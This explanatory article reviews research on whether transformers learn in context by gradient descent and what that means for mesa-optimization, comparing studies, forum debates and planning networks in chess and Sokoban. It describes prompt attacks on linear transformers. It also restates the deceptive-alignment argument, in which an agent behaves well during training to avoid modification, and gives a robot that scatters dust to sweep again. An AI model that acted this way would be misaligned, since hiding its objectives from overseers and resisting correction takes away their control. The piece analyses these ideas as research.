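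An attacker can provably make a one-layer linear transformer predict any chosen value by changing a single example in its prompt. The prediction after one gradient step from zero is a sum with one term per example, so adjusting one label can set the total. But prompts that fooled these linear models did not fool full transformers of the GPT-2 type. Attacks also transferred poorly between full transformers and ordinary least squares. Among larger transformers, they transferred poorly even between models that differed only in the random seed used in training, so the same training recipe may produce different algorithms.

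This paper, which von Oswald co-wrote, is evidence against simply equating trained transformers with either textbook method. It is less decisive about approximate methods because the altered prompts are unlike the training data. Two good approximations to least squares could agree on normal prompts and fail in different ways on strange ones.

Softmax attention may explain some of the difference. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied single attention layers that classify a point after reading labelled points from several classes. They showed that a softmax layer can take a gradient step on a kernel model, which compares inputs using a similarity that falls with distance, and that trained layers behave much like this. Softmax did better than linear attention on harder versions of the task. A softmax layer can adjust both the step size and how quickly similarity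 falls with distance, and its step becomes smaller when many examples lie near the query.

In ordinary gradient descent, the step size doesn't depend on the question the model will answer afterwards. Because the step starts from zero, the prediction combines the examples' answers, giving more weight to nearby examples. Statisticians have long used this kind of weighting as a prediction method in its own right, so "gradient-descent learner" and "weighted combination of examples" are both good descriptions of the layer.

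### Does GPT fine-tune itself?

In December 2022, the same month as von Oswald and colleagues' first paper, Damai Dai and colleagues made the much bolder claim, in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent when they read examples in a prompt, in effect fine-tuning themselves. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples, which changes its weights.

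In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined the evidence. Dai and colleagues had measured how the output of each attention layer changes when a model reads examples and when it is fine-tuned on them. They computed the cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared attention weights in a similar way. Random changes scored close to zero, so the models' scores looked meaningful.

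Deutch and colleagues found that the way Dai and colleagues rescaled the layer outputs could create similarity, so that even two unrelated random changes can score 0.25. They corrected both measures and added an untrained model as a better baseline. An untrained model cannot learn from a prompt, so any similarity it shows cannot come from a learned optimizer. The table gives the corrected scores on five text classification datasets.

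| Dataset | Layer outputs, trained | Layer outputs, untrained | Attention weights, trained | Attention weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For layer outputs, the trained model scores higher than the untrained one only on CB. The results for attention weights are less damaging to Dai and colleagues' claim. There the trained model scores much higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on SST2 and Subj, though most of the scores are low.

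Another problem is that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can respond only to the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the update to a layer also depends on later layers. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning that updates each layer without information from later ones. Across six datasets, this raised the average similarity between the two processes from 0.10 to 0.17 for layer outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. They could not rule out an unrelated cause for the improvement, such as larger updates.

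These results bear much more on Dai et al.'s claim than on von Oswald et al.'s. Deutch et al. point out that the two groups mean different things by gradient descent. Dai et al. claim that reading a prompt imitates an update to the transformer's own weights, while von Oswald et al. claim that the transformer fits a small linear model that exists only in its activations.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenged both claims. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, up to eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where the inner model would be located as they interpreted von Oswald and colleagues' theory. Prompting and fine-tuning gave clearly different accuracies and ranked the likely next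 words differently. Fine-tuning the whole model on 8 examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49%. Fine-tuning it on 512 examples gave 65% to 75%, comparable to prompting with far fewer.

This is good evidence that prompting is not equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning, but it is a weak test of the smaller inner model, because changing a value matrix for 200 passes over the data is very different from fitting a linear model in the activations for a few steps. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible sub-model.

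Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning differs from gradient descent because LLaMA's answers change when the examples are shuffled, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent on one example at a time also depends on order, and that Dai and colleagues had used it that way. Shen and colleagues did test such variants and found that the model was still more sensitive to order. However, von Oswald and colleagues' sequence models would also be sensitive to order, because token binding pairs each answer with whichever question comes next.

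Shen and colleagues also argue that the 2022 construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero, and far fewer are close to zero. But the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates, and the same computation in rotated coordinates would use matrices with few zeros, so their absence is only weak evidence against the construction. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

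### Evidence from attention heads

More recent work on language models has mostly looked for the components that matter for learning from examples, by disabling attention heads and measuring which abilities the model loses. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), Crosbie and Shutova found that models learn significantly worse from examples when the strongest induction heads are removed. These heads find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it.

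Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task. Their models included the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that larger models rely mainly on function-vector heads, and that induction heads may be a precursor to these during training. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar heads that contribute causally to learning abstract relations from examples.

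These findings show where the model carries task information, but not how it computes that information. The model could produce a function vector by fitting the examples, or it could recognize a familiar task and retrieve a representation learned in training. Many researchers describe the second process as Bayesian inference, in which the examples are evidence about which task the model is facing.

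Behavioural evidence is ambiguous too. Several researchers have found that rare or surprising examples influence language models more than common ones. One would expect this if the models learn from their errors, but also if they are Bayesian learners. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that language models behave like gradient descent and like nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar examples.

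Two surveys from 2026 treat the matter as unsettled. *Beyond the Black Box* calls the mechanism "an open question", and *Context-Adaptive Inference* lists learned algorithms, Bayesian inference and specialized heads among the leading hypotheses. These hypotheses could be partly compatible, since a model may recognize some tasks and fit others.

### MesaNet

Von Oswald's group has also built the optimizer directly into language models. The original mesa-layer, which solves a least-squares problem at every position, was too slow to train at scale. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) redesigns the layer so that it can process many positions in parallel and gradually forget old data. The new layer finds the least-squares solution with the conjugate gradient method.

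Von Oswald et al. trained models with 140 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens of text. They compared MesaNet with a transformer and with other recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. At 1 billion parameters, MesaNet predicted text better than all the existing recurrent models on five of six benchmarks, while a recurrent model called Hawk was slightly ahead on the sixth, Lambada. Averaged over the benchmarks, MesaNet did about as well as the transformer, but it was better early in a text and worse later. It scored 10.1% on word-unscrambling tasks with 100 examples, against 7.0% for the transformer. On tasks that require recalling details from the prompt, it scored 41.8%, slightly ahead of the other recurrent models but well behind the transformer's 52.3%.

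A mesa-layer that runs k solver steps needs roughly k times as many arithmetic operations as a simple linear attention layer. The standard setting was 30 steps, but when the solver could stop once its answer was accurate enough, it averaged about 9 with no loss in performance. Von Oswald and colleagues still consider the extra computation MesaNet's biggest shortcoming, although MesaNet's memory use, unlike a transformer's, doesn't grow with the length of the text.

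MesaNet's success shows that solving least-squares problems is useful for predicting text. It doesn't show that ordinary transformers learn to do so, because the researchers built the algorithm into MesaNet. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues had stressed that the learning rules in their transformers were a by-product of training and not part of the design. In MesaNet, training determines only what each layer fits, by shaping its keys, values and rate of forgetting. The MesaNet researchers acknowledge that training discovers the objectives, "though not the optimizers themselves".

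The comparison with transformers gives no indirect support either, because two models can work differently and still predict text equally well on average. The large gap in recall suggests that these two do work differently, since only softmax attention keeps every earlier token available.

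## Whether the finding bears on inner alignment

In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues claim only a toy model of mesa-optimization and say the phenomenon still needs study outside their controlled setting. In an early abstract of their 2022 paper, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, trained transformers "implement gradient descent in their forward pass", as quoted in a sceptical forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*. In the published abstract, they "become mesa-optimizers". The evidence for the early wording is strong for a single linear layer. The later wording brings in an argument about risk, and it is much less clear how far that argument applies to a network that fits a linear model to its input.

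### The 2019 risk argument

Hubinger and colleagues warn that training might produce a powerful optimizer that nobody intended, and that this optimizer might pursue the wrong objective. They are most concerned about objectives and search procedures that "generalize to the real world".

They expect diverse tasks to favour mesa-optimizers, and they illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose training must prepare a network for N situations, each of which needs its own policy. The total effort available is P. Some of it, f(x), can go into building an internal optimizer that contributes x in every situation, and the rest goes into ready-made responses, divided among the N situations. Each situation then gets

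(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, if P is 100 and f(x) is x², the best x for one situation is 0.5, so nearly all the effort goes into ready-made responses. For 10 situations, the best x is 5. For 20 or more, it is 10, and all the effort goes into the internal optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a general search procedure is more compact than the long list of responses it replaces, and that training tends to favour compact solutions. But gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it can reach an optimizer only if partial versions of it already reduce the loss.

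A pseudo-aligned optimizer does well in training for the wrong reason. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust so that it can sweep again.

Deceptive alignment is an extreme case, in which a misaligned optimizer behaves well to avoid correction. Hubinger and colleagues give three necessary conditions. The optimizer's objective must extend across updates to its weights, it must have some model of the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training changes the agent only after the first two of five runs. If the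 agent goes straight to B, training corrects it and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A in the first two runs, it remains unchanged and can reach B in the other three.

### Is a fixed gradient step an optimizer?

In the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong summarizing the 2022 paper, davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought calling such a network an optimizer was "vacuous".

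Nostalgebraist's argument rests on the difference between a program that can differentiate any function and one that computes a single fixed function that happens to be the derivative of another. The transformers compute only the gradient step for squared error. They don't separately represent squared error as an objective, and nobody could retarget them by swapping in a different objective.

If a model predicts the next number in the sequence 1, 2, 4 by multiplying the current one by a weight that starts at 0, its errors are 2 and 4. The gradient step for squared error adds up 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. The step for absolute error uses only the signs of the errors, giving 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. The value matrix of a linear attention layer can rescale an error but cannot replace it with its sign, so switching the objective from squared to absolute error would take a different kind of layer.

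Nostalgebraist adds that without a requirement like this, every program is an optimizer, because one can always invent a function that is maximized by whatever the program does. Hubinger and colleagues had a similar concern, since one can attribute an objective even to a brick's behaviour.

The writer of the forum summary thought it sensible to define an optimizer as a retargetable search process, but wasn't sure how retargetable the process had to be. A prompt might be enough to switch a circuit between three different losses, or the switch might require changing one internal parameter. At some point, altering the circuit amounts to building a new one, and the writer suspected there may be no clear cutoff.

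Von Oswald and colleagues' models arguably fall in between. The squared-error form is fixed, but the prompt supplies the data and so determines which matrix is best. The separator token from the few-shot test changed which pairs the models fitted without changing their weights.

Strictly requiring an optimizer to be retargetable also excludes too much. Suppose a programmer fits a line by repeating w ← w + η(y − wx)x. Most people would call this an optimizer, although the code never computes the squared error and the programmer would have to rewrite it to use another loss.

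The 2019 definition has several parts, and the trained models meet some better than others:

- **A space of candidates.** In the one-layer model, the candidates are the possible matrices Φ. In Proposition 2, the construction for deeper models, the network refines a vector x instead. Both are reasonable search spaces, although the network never writes out Φ as a separate object.
- **A search.** One layer takes one step from a fixed starting point, which is a search only in a thin sense. Repeated refinement in deeper models is more like ordinary training, which Hubinger and colleagues do count as optimization.
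- **Candidates that score high.** The deeper models do well here, since their predictions approach those of least squares. A single step improves the fit only if its size suits the sequence.
- **An explicitly represented objective.** No known component computes the in-context loss. In the constructions, the layers compute prediction errors, or the gap between Ax and sₜ, which tell a gradient method which way to move. Whether that is explicit enough depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

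The deeper models therefore fit the definition better, but the evidence about their internal algorithm is weaker. The one-layer model, which researchers understand almost completely, least resembles a search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

A further difficulty is that the task is fixed in the regression experiments, whereas a language model may have to infer it from the prompt. Nostalgebraist points out that a circuit with a fixed objective cannot explain how a model learns if the model has to work out the objective from its context. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* makes a related point with questions about capital cities. GPT already has the information that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the examples in the prompt mainly show that it should answer the question rather than, say, continue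 with more questions.

### Fitting data and acting in the world

Another commenter accepted that the networks contain an optimization process but doubted that this mattered much for safety. Arguments about power-seeking concern consequentialist optimizers, which choose outputs by their effects on the world. Such a system may have reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown, because these help with many goals. Processes that minimize (x² − 2)² or fit a matrix to a sequence have no such reason.

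One reply was that the 2019 definition does not require consequentialism, and that such a requirement would exclude the training process itself, which is plainly an optimizer. This settles whether the term "mesa-optimizer" applies to these networks, but not whether they are dangerous. A better reply concedes that the networks only optimize how well an internal model fits the data in the prompt. On this view, the paper matters because it weakens one argument against expecting deceptive alignment, that an internal optimizer is too inefficient or unnatural for training to produce. It does not refute the argument that training favours optimizers whose only objective is accurate prediction.

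Von Oswald et al.'s result is weaker evidence that training produces optimizers that don't use gradient descent. Linear attention is already close to a gradient step, so training needed to change little to produce one. An optimizer that compares plans for action may be much harder for training to produce.

Hubinger and colleagues also predicted that mesa-optimization in the systems of 2019 would probably require an artificial setup designed to produce it. The 2022 experiments fit that description. The 2023 experiments fit it less well because their training objective was plainer, but the researchers still chose sequences that made learning from context necessary.

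None of the three conditions for deceptive alignment appears to hold in these models. The in-context loss covers a single sequence and does not extend across weight updates. The fitted matrix relates one element of the sequence to the next, and the task gives the network no information about its own training or when it will end.

Safety publications have used this research in different ways. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) takes the experiments as evidence that transformers can, in principle, mesa-optimize in controlled settings. It lists which mesa-objectives transformers support as a key unknown. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes mesa-optimization as learned models pursuing objectives that diverge from their training goals, and cites work on in-context learning as a development of the hypothesis. But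 the 2019 definition does not require divergence, and evidence that a network fits data in its prompt is not evidence that its goals diverge from those of training.

### Two comparisons with the 2019 argument

The fixed-system control offers a rough test of the claim that diversity favours mesa-optimizers. Von Oswald and colleagues found neither of their proposed optimizers when all sequences shared one system (N was effectively 1), but found evidence for both when every sequence had a new system (N was practically unlimited). Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 model predicts a difference in this direction, although this comparison is an interpretation, since the control was not designed to test that model.

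The control barely tests the compression argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization". "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that training on even a single maze could produce a general path-finding algorithm, if the maze were so long that the algorithm had a shorter description than the route. The fixed system in the control was a 10-by-10 matrix, which a network can easily store. A fairer test would use one system too large for the network to memorize.

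The few-shot test can be interpreted as a harmless case of pseudo-alignment. Von Oswald and colleagues write that token binding builds a training set from the context, and that this defines the mesa-objective. In the training sequences, each element really did depend on the one before, so fitting every neighbouring pair was a good way to predict the next element. In the few-shot prompts, nearly half of the pairs joined an answer to an unrelated question, but the models still fitted them.

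In the earlier doubling prompt 1, 2, 3, the correct weight is 2. But because of the false pair 2 → 3, the in-context loss is 0.5 at that weight and only 0.1 at 1.6. An optimizer that chooses 1.6 has fully minimized its objective, but that objective no longer matches the task.

This resembles Hubinger and colleagues' example of a robot that sweeps dusty floors, because in both cases a proxy served the training objective only under training conditions. It also shows what they call unidentifiability, because "fit every neighbouring pair" and "fit the pairs that belong together" were equally consistent with the training data.

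The example shows how an internal objective can differ from the training objective while the optimizer keeps working, though one could fairly object that this is just ordinary regression on badly formatted data, which people don't normally call misalignment. The example also does not show that the network would resist correction, and the separator token removed much of the error.

### Building the optimizer in

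The 2023 paper prompted another discussion on LessWrong, about the mesa-layer, which solves a least-squares problem by design. One reader joked that safety researchers had theorized about mesa-optimizers as a cautionary tale and that capabilities researchers had now built one. Another thought the layer might help with alignment, because it is better to understand and engineer mesa-optimization than to have it "mysteriously emerge". A third doubted that such layers would give much control over what the whole network ends up optimizing for.

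Others saw more value in understanding the learned algorithm than in the layer. If a model builds a training set from its prompt, researchers might be able to edit that set directly. They might also find out why a method for removing unwanted behaviour fails on a model that learns this way. The commenter who suggested this called it a "fanciful story", and nobody in the exchange had tested it.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that if designers build an optimization algorithm into a network and let training supply only the objective, training is less likely to produce a hidden optimizer. The mesa-layer fits this description well.

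They also hoped that built-in optimization would let designers specify or directly train the objective. The mesa-layer helps much less with this. Designers choose squared error, but training determines what the keys and values represent, based on what helps the network predict. A designer can therefore know that each layer solves a least-squares problem without knowing what the quantities in it represent. The sceptic's doubt seems justified, though the layer makes one part of the computation easier to inspect.

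### Networks that learned to plan

In the debate over the 2022 paper, one commenter predicted that someone would find consequentialist mesa-optimizers in Decision Transformers, which are transformers trained to choose actions. Researchers have since found learned planning in other networks that play games.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. Altering the network's activations on the squares of those future moves changed its output unusually strongly. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

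*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles on which learned priors override the look-ahead. These results are good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but they don't identify an objective by which it compares those moves.

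The evidence from Sokoban is more detailed. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in planning algorithm. They found plans in its activations and showed that changing the plans changed its behaviour. The learned algorithm resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

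In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an earlier study of the same kind of network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they did not equate having a plan with search, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search, partly because they found no representation of how valuable each plan was.

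Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the planning mechanism from the weights. Particular channels store the direction a box will move from each square. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and remove it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

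To test whether these channels mattered, the researchers erased their stored information at each step. Erasing the information in all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in the 37 other channels reduced the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 random path channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues write that the in-context regression result "doesn't constitute agentic behavior", and that their own work answers the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Their network does match the 2019 account better. It compares possible courses of action and chooses among them, and its plans are about the state of a world, though only a small simulated one. Moving a target on the board changes the plan, so the network is also retargetable in a limited way, but its weights fix what counts as success.

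The objective is less clear-cut. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the network has a learned value function (an estimate of how good an action is) and locate it in the path activations. In their more detailed discussion, they write more cautiously that these activations resemble a value function but differ from a typical one in several ways. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so longer plans should have lower values, but the activations don't record a plan's length. The network usually prefers short paths because they connect a box to its target sooner. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

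This is a gap between the training reward and the network's internal values, and Taufeeque and colleagues call it benign. The forum prediction was therefore roughly right about the kind of optimizer, though not about the architecture. The Sokoban network matches what Hubinger and colleagues described more closely than a transformer fitting a linear model does, but its only input is a picture of the board, which contains no information about its training or how to avoid modification.
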